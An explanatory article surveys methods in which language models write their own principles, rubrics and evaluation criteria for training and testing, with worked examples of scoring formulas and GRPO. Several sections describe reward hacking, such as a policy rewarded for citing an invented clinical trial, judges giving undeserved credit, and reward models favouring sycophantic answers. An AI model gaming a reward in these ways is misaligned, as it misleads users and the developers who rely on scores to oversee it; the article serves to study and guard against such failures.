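# AI Systems That Write Their Own Principles, Rubrics and Evaluation Criteria

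## Who writes the criteria, and what can go wrong with them

Developers shape a large language model's behaviour with further training and test the model before release. Both jobs need a standard for what counts as a good answer. For arithmetic the standard can be an answer key, and for code it can be a program that runs and checks it. A medical question or a legal memo has no answer key, so for a long time people judged each answer themselves. Many developers now write the standard down and have a second model apply it, and increasingly they let a model write the standard too.

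A model may write principles, rubrics or tests. A principle is a general statement of what good output is, meant to apply across many tasks, such as "do not help one person harm another". A constitution is a document of principles that a developer uses to train a model, as in the 2022 training method Constitutional AI. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring answers to one task or one kind of task. Each criterion is usually a yes/no question about the answer. A model-written evaluation is a test of model behaviour whose questions, scenarios or scoring rules were written by a model.

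In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat principles and rubrics as one object at two levels of detail. In their notation, a constitution is a probability distribution over criteria before the prompt is known, and a rubric is what that distribution becomes once the prompt is known. They don't claim that every system computes such probabilities. The notation does help explain why a bad principle can do more harm than a bad criterion, since it can affect every rubric that a model derives from it rather than just one.

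### The parts of the loop

The policy is the model being trained. A rubric generator writes the criteria, a judge applies them to the policy's answers, and the resulting score is the reward that training tries to raise. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this process to train a model on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, using a reference answer. The policy, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), wrote 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the training algorithm used the scores to update the policy. A test uses the same parts, but the score goes to a person instead of being used to update the policy.

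One model can fill several or all of these roles. The only check on the loop is then outside evidence, meaning information that the models in the loop did not produce, such as human labels, expert criteria, program checks, or the reference answers in this experiment.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A single score is hard to interpret, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two answers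 more likely and the last two less likely. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, whereas the older method, PPO, needs another model of about the policy's size to supply one. A penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model limits the changes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if every answer in the group earns the same reward, the comparison comes to zero and only the penalty affects the policy.

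Reinforcement learning works very well where a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They credit hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Rubrics are an attempt to get the same effect where no such verifier exists. Gunjal and colleagues note that the answer-key case is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. The same mathematics therefore applies to rubrics in general, but something else has to provide the reliability that the verifier provided.

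### Why developers hand the writing over

Expert criteria are slow and expensive to produce. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in the medical benchmark HealthBench, and they call the cost prohibitive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, three experts in turn worked on the reference answer and rubric for each of 872 tasks. Each expert was paid $44.10 to $73.50 per task, for a total of about $154,000, or some $177 a task. That is affordable for a benchmark, but training uses far more prompts. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 in medicine alone, and expert rubrics for those would cost roughly $3.5 million at the same rate.

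A finished rubric does save labour, since a judge can apply it to any number of answers. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, and a scoring model went on to produce more than 216,000 scores. They put the cost of model-written rubrics at about a thousandth of the clinicians'. (Several of these researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system they were testing.)

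People therefore put their effort into writing and checking the standard instead of judging single answers. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the core audit areas, a model extended their structure to the remaining tasks, and accountants revised the results after comparing them with several models' submissions. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark, including the rubrics. They developed much of their feedback in joint discussion, so the paper reports no figure for how often two accountants would have agreed.

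*PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, had models draft the rubrics and six experts revise them in two rounds, which took about 150 hours of human work. The team then tried the rubrics on 30 tasks, using sample solutions that its annotators had completed to different degrees. They found more to fix, so trying out a rubric evidently catches problems that reading it misses.

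Researchers disagree about how much of this work to hand over to models. For Shan and Shao, one advantage of rubrics is that models can write and refine them "without external supervision", and *EvoLM* (2026) does this by evolving the rubrics and the policy together. By contrast, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, has experts write every criterion, and Shah and colleagues want clinicians' rubrics to remain the baseline for validating rubrics written by a model. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues take a middle position, in which a model suggests criteria and people edit them and grade a sample of outputs.

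### From verdicts to a score

The judge's yes/no verdicts have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The formula adds the weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets and the absolute weights of the faults it avoids, then divides the total by the sum of all absolute weights, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

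Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria. Explaining which signs call for urgent care is worth 5. Asking the child's age is worth 3. Recommending aspirin, which doctors generally advise against for feverish children, has weight −4. An answer that explains the warning signs, forgets to ask the age and leaves aspirin out scores (5 + 0 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. (A blank page scores 4/12, about 0.33, because it doesn't recommend aspirin either.)

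If that answer also cited a clinical trial that never took place, all three verdicts and the score of 0.75 would stay the same, because no criterion covers invented evidence. Training can reinforce the fabrication. A second answer that includes the invented trial but also asks the child's age scores 12/12, or 1. If it forms a GRPO group with the honest answer, which scores 0.75, the honest answer receives −1 and the fabricating one +1. The update then favours the whole fabricating answer, including the invented trial. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

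Other weighting schemes have the same gap. *PRBench* uses whole numbers from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Gunjal and colleagues had the generator label each item, then set the weight for each label by hand, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the full rubric and asking for a single overall rating. This avoids tuning weights and leaves the judge some room to notice what the rubric left out, but nobody can trace the score back to particular criteria.

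### A wrong criterion, an omission, a wrong verdict

A criterion is wrong when it rewards something people don't want or penalises something they do. Accurate judging doesn't fix this, because a judge that applies a bad criterion correctly still rewards the wrong behaviour. A special case is the self-serving criterion, which rewards what the model that wrote it already does, whether or not anyone wants it. For example, a model that usually ends its answers with a bulleted summary might unintentionally write a rubric that gives points for bulleted summaries. Human authors make mistakes too. Independent experts who reviewed the expert-written criteria in *PRBench* agreed with 93.9% of them, leaving about one in sixteen in dispute.

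An omission is something that matters to quality or safety but that no criterion mentions, like the invented trial. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for falsehood or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%, so people also favor rewarding content, but less strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that an author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not all the ways an answer can mislead. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it doesn't depend on a special theory of language models.

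A judge can also misapply a sound criterion. For example, it might credit an answer with explaining which signs call for urgent care when the answer only advises a parent to "see a doctor if worried". Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority view of three leading models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors gave undeserved credit, with 37.1% false positives and 1.0% false negatives. Because the panel also consists of models, these figures miss any mistakes that the judge and the panel share. One known source of undeserved credit is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of its model family, too generously.

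GRPO can amplify a single judging error. If 16 answers deserve the same reward and the judge wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of nearly +4, however small the criterion's weight. The policy then learns only the judge's mistake from that prompt.

Chen and colleagues divide the reliability of rubrics into how well they are written and how faithfully they are applied. Wrong criteria and omissions are both faults in the writing, but omissions are harder to find because they leave nothing on the page for a careful reader to object to. A better judge helps reduce wrong verdicts but doesn't fix the rubric's own faults.

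The acceptance test that Shah and colleagues used shows how hard it is to check a rubric for every flaw at once. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes on a case. A rubric passed only if, over three scoring runs, the worst note's highest score stayed below the best note's lowest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. A rubric that fails may contain a poor criterion, or the scoring model may have misread a good one. A rubric that passes may still lack a criterion it needs. For example, it could miss a fabrication that appears in both notes, because penalizing both would not change their order.

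### Two kinds of drift

Rubric drift happens when repeated rewriting or training moves model-written criteria away from what people intended. Shan and Shao call it "criterion drift" and list it among the risks of updating rubric and policy together. Training in *EvoLM* creates such pressure by rewarding any criterion that widens the gap between the judge's scores for preferred and dispreferred answers, which favours concrete checks. Over 100 prompts, 0.3% of the trained generator's criteria were bare labels, compared with 21.9% for an untrained generator. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked the rubric for one problem about a rectangle through training, and by step 350 the rubric contained the exact equation for the area.

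This kind of change isn't drift in itself, and a weak judge may well apply the concrete version more accurately. But a criterion can distinguish sharply between answers and still measure something irrelevant, and counts of labels and equations can't show whether it does.

Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners grade model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. This isn't necessarily an error, since a reviewer may have found out what they want.

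A worse rubric is easy to confuse with a change in the reviewer's standards. Suppose a reviewer approves a rubric in March and rejects the model's rewrite of it in June. The rewrite may be worse, or the reviewer may have changed their mind. Someone has to show the reviewer the March version again to find out which.

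## Training experiments in which models write their own principles

Constitutional AI (2022) and SELF-ALIGN (2023) both begin with principles that people wrote. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a fixed constitution and learns from the criticisms. The developers then train a preference model, which estimates which of two answers is better, and use it for reinforcement learning. SELF-ALIGN puts a small set of principles into the model's prompt and trains the model on the answers it then gives. Neither method needs a person to label every answer, and anyone can read all the principles before training starts.

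### From written principles to discovered ones

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) object in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* that a fixed constitution requires experts to foresee every nuance and to amend the rules by hand as new cases turn up. To avoid this, several methods have a model derive the principles from data.

*IterAlign* (2024) derives principles from a model's failures. Red teaming, which means prompting the model to provoke bad answers, exposes its weak spots. A stronger model such as GPT-4 then proposes principles to address them, and the weaker model trains on new answers written to follow those principles. Harmlessness improved by up to 13.5% on safety benchmarks. People set the general aims (helpful, harmless, honest) and do little else. However, the method can only produce principles for failures that the red teaming finds.

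Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from preference labels. Given pairs of answers and a record of which one an annotator chose, they look for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the share of the model's choices that match the original ones.

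A model sees one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups near-duplicates and takes one principle from each group. The model then votes on the pairs under each principle separately, and the algorithm keeps the principles whose correct votes most outnumber their wrong ones. It also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This testing seems to provide most of the benefit. Results fell on every dataset when the team left it out, but fell only slightly when they simplified how the model proposed principles.

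In the tests on real data, people supplied the labels. They can also read and edit the finished list, but nobody has to approve it. Findeis and colleagues used their constitutions to prompt a judge, not to train a policy.

Ramji and colleagues train a model to write its own principles using a method called Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), which needs a good reference answer for each prompt. The model writes a first answer. If that isn't close enough to the reference, the model sees the reference and proposes several principles that would improve the answer. It then revises the answer under each principle without seeing the reference. Each revision's score is its gain in similarity to the reference over the first answer, or zero if there is no gain. For example, if the first answer has a similarity of 0.40, a revision with a similarity of 0.55 scores 0.15, and one with a similarity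 of 0.35 scores zero. The model trains on the best revision and the principle behind it, and then the process repeats.

Over three rounds, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gained 8 to 10% in win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, before progress levelled off. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a "principle" could simply carry the reference answer's content into the revision. They think their prompt discourages exact copying, and results were similar when they replaced each principle with a representative of a cluster of similar ones. That is fairly reassuring, because a principle shared by many prompts can contain little of any one answer's text.

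Rubric drift could also set in over repeated rounds, even if the win rate rises. The reference answers limit drift to some extent, because a principle survives only if it moves an answer closer to its reference. But an answer can become more like its reference in tone or length and still miss the point. To measure drift, people would have to compare principles from the first and third rounds without knowing which round each came from.

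### Self-Principled Critique Tuning, step by step

In April 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University went further by having a reward model write new principles for every query. A reward model scores answers, usually by producing only a number. The model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead produces text, and a program extracts the scores from it.

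The model receives a query and one or more answers. It writes a few principles, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Each list of principles applies to a single query, so it is effectively a rubric. In one example, a student asks for an exam review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. The model assigns 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement, and scores the two answers 8 and 9. The second answer is also the one labelled as better, but a conventional reward model built on the same base model ranked the first higher.

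Training begins with rejective fine-tuning. An existing DeepSeek model judges each set of answers three times. The team discards every attempt that picks the wrong answer, and drops the query as too easy if all three attempts are right. The team also collects attempts in which the prompt gives away the best answer, though in these the model sometimes cuts its critique short. The new model then learns to write principles and critiques in the right format by training on the 186,000 examples from this process, mixed with 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

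The next stage is rule-based online reinforcement learning, using GRPO with four attempts per query. The rule gives an attempt a reward of +1 if the model scores the answer labeled best above all the others, and −1 otherwise. For a query with only one answer, the score must match the answer's label of correct or incorrect.

This reward doesn't depend on what the principles say. If the better of two answers also sounds more confident, attempts that rely on "be accurate" and attempts that rely on "sound confident" both earn +1, so GRPO reinforces them equally on that query. Training can favour accuracy over confidence only on queries where the accurate answer is the hesitant one and is labelled as better. If annotators tended to choose confident answers whether or not they were right, training will favour "sound confident".

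The trained model can judge the same answers many times, with new principles and a new answer order each time, and a program adds up the scores. Over 32 runs, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which helps separate answers that would tie on a ten-point scale. Liu and colleagues also train a meta reward model, which estimates whether a run has picked the right answer. In their main setting, the program adds up only the scores from the half of the runs that the meta reward model rates highest.

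### How much the principles contribute

Liu and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter version on four sets of preference data. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the answer labeled best, averaged over the four sets.

| Setting | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method, one deterministic run | 69.9 |
| The same, without writing principles | 67.5 |
| The same, without the rejection-sampled examples | 68.7 |
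| Full method, 8 runs with voting | 70.6 |
| The same, without writing principles | 68.0 |
| Full method, 32 runs with voting | 71.0 |
| 32 runs, with the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Writing principles adds 2.4 points in a single run and 2.6 points with voting over eight runs, so the gain is modest and hardly grows with voting. Liu and colleagues suggest that many sets of principles together cover more of the ways one might judge an answer. If that were the main reason voting works, one would expect the gain to grow more.

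A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the principles better, because it keeps GPT-4o as the judge and changes only the principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the right answer 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 78.1% with principles from the trained DeepSeek model. On a set of instruction-following comparisons, the figures were 56.0%, 55.6% and 58.3%, in the same order. GPT-4o's own principles did not improve its accuracy, but training the DeepSeek model against labels produced principles that helped a different model.

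Even this result is ambiguous, because the trained model is given the answers before it writes the principles and can choose principles that suit the answer it already favours. If one answer is full of metaphors, for example, giving metaphors 30% of the weight nearly reveals which answer the model prefers. GPT-4o may therefore have benefited from better principles or from a hint about the other model's preference. Having the trained model write its principles from the query alone would help distinguish these explanations.

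The model also depended on outside evidence. Removing the mathematics data, where a rule can check the final answer, lowered accuracy on the benchmark Reward Bench from 86.0% to 83.0%, while removing the principles lowered it to 82.0%. On pairs of answers to questions with a known solution, the model was right 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Voting over 32 runs raised this to 60.4%, and the meta reward model raised it to 63.2%. Showing the model the correct solution raised it to 91.6%, which suggests that self-written principles don't make up for not knowing the answer.

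The method also depends on labels throughout. Liu and colleagues use them to choose which attempts to keep for fine-tuning, to set the reward in reinforcement learning, and to train the meta reward model. HelpSteer2-Preference contains human annotations, but UltraFeedback consists of feedback from AI models, and the mathematics labels come from checking final answers by rule. The team also used internal data and relabelled part of UltraFeedback because of quality problems. They don't give a total for the human labels, so their results can't show how few would have been enough.

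The paper tests the reward model as a judge and leaves its use in training a policy to future work. Picking the better of two existing answers is easier than giving accurate scores to a policy that is learning to raise those scores.

### Keeping the principles and delegating the detail

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, object to reward models that choose their own principles for a more basic reason, which is that two rankings of the same answers can both be reasonable under different criteria. A customer-service chatbot may need brevity while a research assistant needs detail, and the answers alone don't show which is needed. They therefore trained a reward model to follow whatever principle a person gives it, using principles from a set of 200 they curated by hand.

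To build their test set, Yu and colleagues had four models score and rank answers under a given principle. An algorithm extracted the ranking on which most of the models agreed, and two people checked whether it followed the principle. The test set includes only the 1,002 rankings that both people accepted. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, which indicates moderate agreement after discounting the agreement expected by chance. They were judging only whether a ranking fit a stated principle, and people would probably not agree more about which principles to adopt.

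In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division of labour to a complete constitution. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 329 rubric items from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Each item defines one behaviour, sets out a scoring scale and quotes the passage it comes from, so a reader can compare the two. The principles in STaPLe and Self-Principled Critique Tuning have no such source text.

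GPT-5.4-mini then scored the same answers repeatedly to find items it applied inconsistently, and other models reworded those items over several passes. The team tested each rewrite on held-out answers from a human preference dataset, checking whether scores had become more consistent and whether the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers kept the same sign. This is a partial check for rubric drift. It would catch a rewrite that reversed an item's meaning, but not one that made the item measure a neighbouring behaviour that people also prefer.

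The item on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows why consistency isn't enough. The model's first version relied on features such as praise. But praise may be deserved, so a judge can count compliments consistently without measuring sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the item with a comparison in which the grader obtains a new answer to the same prompt, with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the model's judgement of the work changes.

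To turn item scores into a reward, they needed weights. They kept 89 items, mostly those whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative. The model about to be trained scored candidate answers on these items, then ranked the same answers with the full constitution in front of it. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores, and the fit assumes that the model picks answer $y$ from a set of candidates with probability

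$$P(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}},\qquad r(y)=\sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(y)$$

where $\phi_k(y)$ is the answer's score on item $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the item's weight. The best weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable. No person ranked anything, so the weights describe how the model applied the constitution.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, meaning its rankings favoured sycophantic answers, even though the constitution in its prompt explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hidden among the parameters, but here anyone could read the weight and correct it. After the researchers penalised sycophancy and retrained, all three models' ratings of a piece of writing depended less on whether the user claimed to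 like or dislike it. This was also true for written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

Changing other weights had similar effects. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount made the trained models' answers more conservative, including on seven groups of political topics absent from training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers to risky requests both more helpful and more harmful. The two adjustments were mostly independent, although raising the weight on helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal.

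In a further test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels. Models recommended one of two jobs to a named person, and the researchers flipped a growing share of the preferences to favour the stereotypical choice for that person's gender. Policies trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. This is because the rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none that records which gender benefits, so fitting it to the corrupted labels can't directly produce a preference for stereotypes.

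Changing an item's weight changed the behaviour it names in new answers, which is better evidence that the items measure those behaviours than a good fit to rankings would be. A model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the answers for political lean, helpfulness and harm. The training also used only weak optimisation. For each prompt, the policy learned to imitate the best answer from a fixed pool, which gave it little opportunity to search for answers that exploit the items. Gaebler and colleagues say that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking, and that this could appear in behaviours missing from the rubric.

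### Principles that fit the labels and principles people want

If a method's principles help a judge predict choices it hasn't seen, they have captured a pattern in those choices, but this is little evidence that the pattern is a good one. Findeis and colleagues took 65 pairs of answers, reversed every majority preference, and had GPT-4o write a constitution from the result. On 65 other reversed pairs, following the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 27% to 66%, which means it more often chose the answers that most annotators had rejected.

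Models can also turn faults in ordinary preference labels into principles. Some constitutions that Findeis and colleagues derived from the unreversed data recommended verbose or redundant answers. In two larger datasets of human preferences, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices to which it applied. Few of the annotators would probably endorse that principle, and they may have chosen longer answers because those were more thorough. Findeis and colleagues point out that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

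The constitutions also depend on who provided the labels. In one test, researchers derived separate constitutions for two groups of annotators born in different regions. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail. A judge given a group's constitution predicted that group's choices better than a judge without one, but neither group's constitutions worked well for the other group. A benchmark that pooled the two groups would reward some compromise between them that both groups might reject if they saw it written down.

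A model can't settle this by revising its principles again, because revision alone adds no new information about what people want. One way to get such information is to ask people about the principles directly. Another is to find a case on which two constitutions that fit the labels equally well disagree, and have a person decide it.

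## Training experiments in which models write the scoring rubrics

Unlike a general principle, a rubric can include details of a single task, such as the correct dose of a drug. In the simplest experiments, a model writes the rubrics before training starts and nobody changes them afterwards. In newer ones, the model keeps writing rubrics while the policy learns. A program then has to pick out the good ones without human review, and the methods differ mainly in the criteria it uses.

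### Rubrics written from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric generator a reference answer for each question. In one of their medical examples, a man has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. The generator wrote seven criteria based on this answer, and the two with the highest weight require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150. If the reference answer had contained the wrong dose, the rubric would have included the error, and training would have rewarded the policy for repeating it.

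Other reference answers give much less to check a rubric against. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence in favour of ethanol. The model again wrote seven criteria, and only one of them can be checked against that sentence. Another criterion gives 4 points for explaining what "immulcifiers" do, a word the model copied from the question and presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". A reference answer therefore doesn't always provide outside evidence for the whole rubric.

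The main baseline was a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics produced relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from the policy learning what that model scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

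A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when it had only the reference, and 32.0% when it had a rubric that the model wrote without seeing the reference. Rubrics based on the reference answers gave 35.9%. The rubric and the reference each add about 8 points alone, and 12 points together. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against the reference, but in this experiment the rubric written without the reference beat the reference alone by 0.3 points.

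Gunjal and colleagues conclude that human guidance is crucial for good rubrics. This is a reasonable reading for HealthBench, because clinicians had vetted ideal answers for 4,203 of the 5,000 conversations. But they also say that reference answers may come from "experts or stronger LLMs". A reference answer from a stronger LLM passes on that model's knowledge, and a person may not have checked it.

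A stronger rubric generator can partly make up for the missing reference. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without one, the policy scored 34.2%. It scored 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is about the size of the policy, and 32.7% with rubrics from a Qwen model ten times larger. With physicians' rubrics, it scored 34.8%. Differences this small are weak evidence, since what appears to be the same setup scores 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in another.

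When the team kept only the rubric's essential criteria, the score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing every pitfall criterion left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes answers will contain, so the pitfalls they write seldom catch anything. If so, asking a model to add more negative criteria won't do much about omissions.

### Rubrics derived from preferences

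Preference labels are easier to collect than ideal answers, and they also give the rubric generator a worse answer to compare with the better one. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1-mini a prompt and two or more answers, ranked from better to worse. The model writes "hard rules", which are requirements stated in the prompt, and "principles", which describe what makes the better answers better. The instructions forbid principles that mention particular facts or names, so that the rubric applies to answers the model hasn't seen.

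A model then uses the new rubric to choose between two answers, and the team discards the example if that choice disagrees with the label. One copy of Qwen3-8B learns to write the remaining rubrics from the prompt alone, and another learns to apply them.

This generator never sees the answers, so unlike the reward model in Self-Principled Critique Tuning, it can't tailor its criteria to one of them. In one test case, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose the longer answer, which broke the limit, and the output of one stated that both answers kept to it. The generated rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, so the judge checked it first and chose the shorter answer.

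The trained pair of models averaged 70.1% across ten tests of picking the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size and 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. The 12-point improvement over the untrained model comes from both better rubrics and a better judge. Because that comparison removes the labels, the filtering and the fine-tuning all at once, it can't show how much the labels contributed.

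A comparison using two commercial models, neither trained for the task, better isolates the effect of the rubrics. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite picked the better answer 64.9% of the time by itself and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly half the improvement came from one test of following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might otherwise overlook, and they can reduce accuracy when it doesn't.

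Liu, Xu and colleagues also used the system to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's scores improved, though the advantage over using other reward models was small. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, its score rose from 77.3% to 79.5%, while two conventional reward models lowered it to 76.0%. On HealthBench it rose from 21.6% to 23.8%, compared with 22.5% and 22.7% for two other reward models. The average over two chat benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 48.6%, compared with 47.9% for a conventional reward model.

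Many of the labels that the paper calls human preferences didn't come from people. For some of the instruction data, programs checked which answers met the requirements. For the medical and scientific data, two reward models ranked answers from several language models. The HealthBench experiment used rubrics from the scientific part of the collection, so the preferences behind them were largely other models' rankings. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

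### Saturation

A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy improves, because a criterion that every answer meets can't favour one answer over another. This is called saturation. Suppose a rubric has two criteria of equal weight, and half of the answers in a GRPO group meet both while the other half meet only the second. GRPO turns their rewards of 1 and 0.5 into advantages of +1 and −1, which would be the same without the second criterion. A criterion that no answer meets also gives no signal.

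The obvious remedy is to write harder criteria as training goes on, and several methods reward the rubric generator for criteria that distinguish between current answers. But a saturated criterion may still be worth keeping. For example, if no current answer contains an invented source, a criterion against invented sources has no effect on training. If a later version of the policy starts inventing sources, the criterion will affect training again, provided it is still in the rubric.

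### Criteria that must predict a correct answer

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer, on mathematics problems. These problems have answer keys, but a key can't distinguish careful working from a lucky guess, and the rubrics are meant to fill that gap. One model both solves the problems and writes the rubrics, using a different prompt for each task. A separate judge stays frozen during training.

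Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy tries the same problem eight times.
2. For each attempt, the model writes 5 to 15 criteria and gives each one positive or negative points.
3. The judge checks the attempts against the criteria.
4. A program compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key and keeps the criteria that count as valid.
5. The policy receives +1 or −1 for its final answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 for how well its working meets the valid criteria.
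6. The rubric generator receives the share of its criteria that were valid, plus a reward for using the right format.

A criterion $k$ is valid if

$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{std}(v_k) > 0$$

where $v_k$ lists the judge's verdicts on that criterion across the eight attempts, as ones and zeros, and $z$ records which attempts reached the correct answer. The first condition requires attempts that meet the criterion to be right more often than those that don't. The second excludes saturated criteria.

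Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct. If three correct attempts and one wrong attempt meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion is valid. If two correct and two wrong attempts meet it, the correlation is 0 and the criterion isn't valid. A generator that writes ten criteria, six of them valid, scores 0.6. When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, no criterion can be valid because correctness doesn't vary.

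With only eight attempts, a criterion that has nothing to do with correctness can pass the test by luck. If four of the attempts are correct and four meet the criterion, this will happen about 24% of the time. The noise should partly average out over many problems, since the generator is rewarded more for criteria that work consistently. On any single problem, though, the policy may be learning from several meaningless criteria.

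The formula as printed would also throw out valid criteria that carry negative points. The judge marks a penalty as "true" when the fault is present, and a real fault should appear more often in wrong attempts, so the penalty would correlate negatively with correctness. The researchers' code may handle penalties differently. If it doesn't, the method is even more biased toward rewarding content over penalising faults than ordinary model-written rubrics are.

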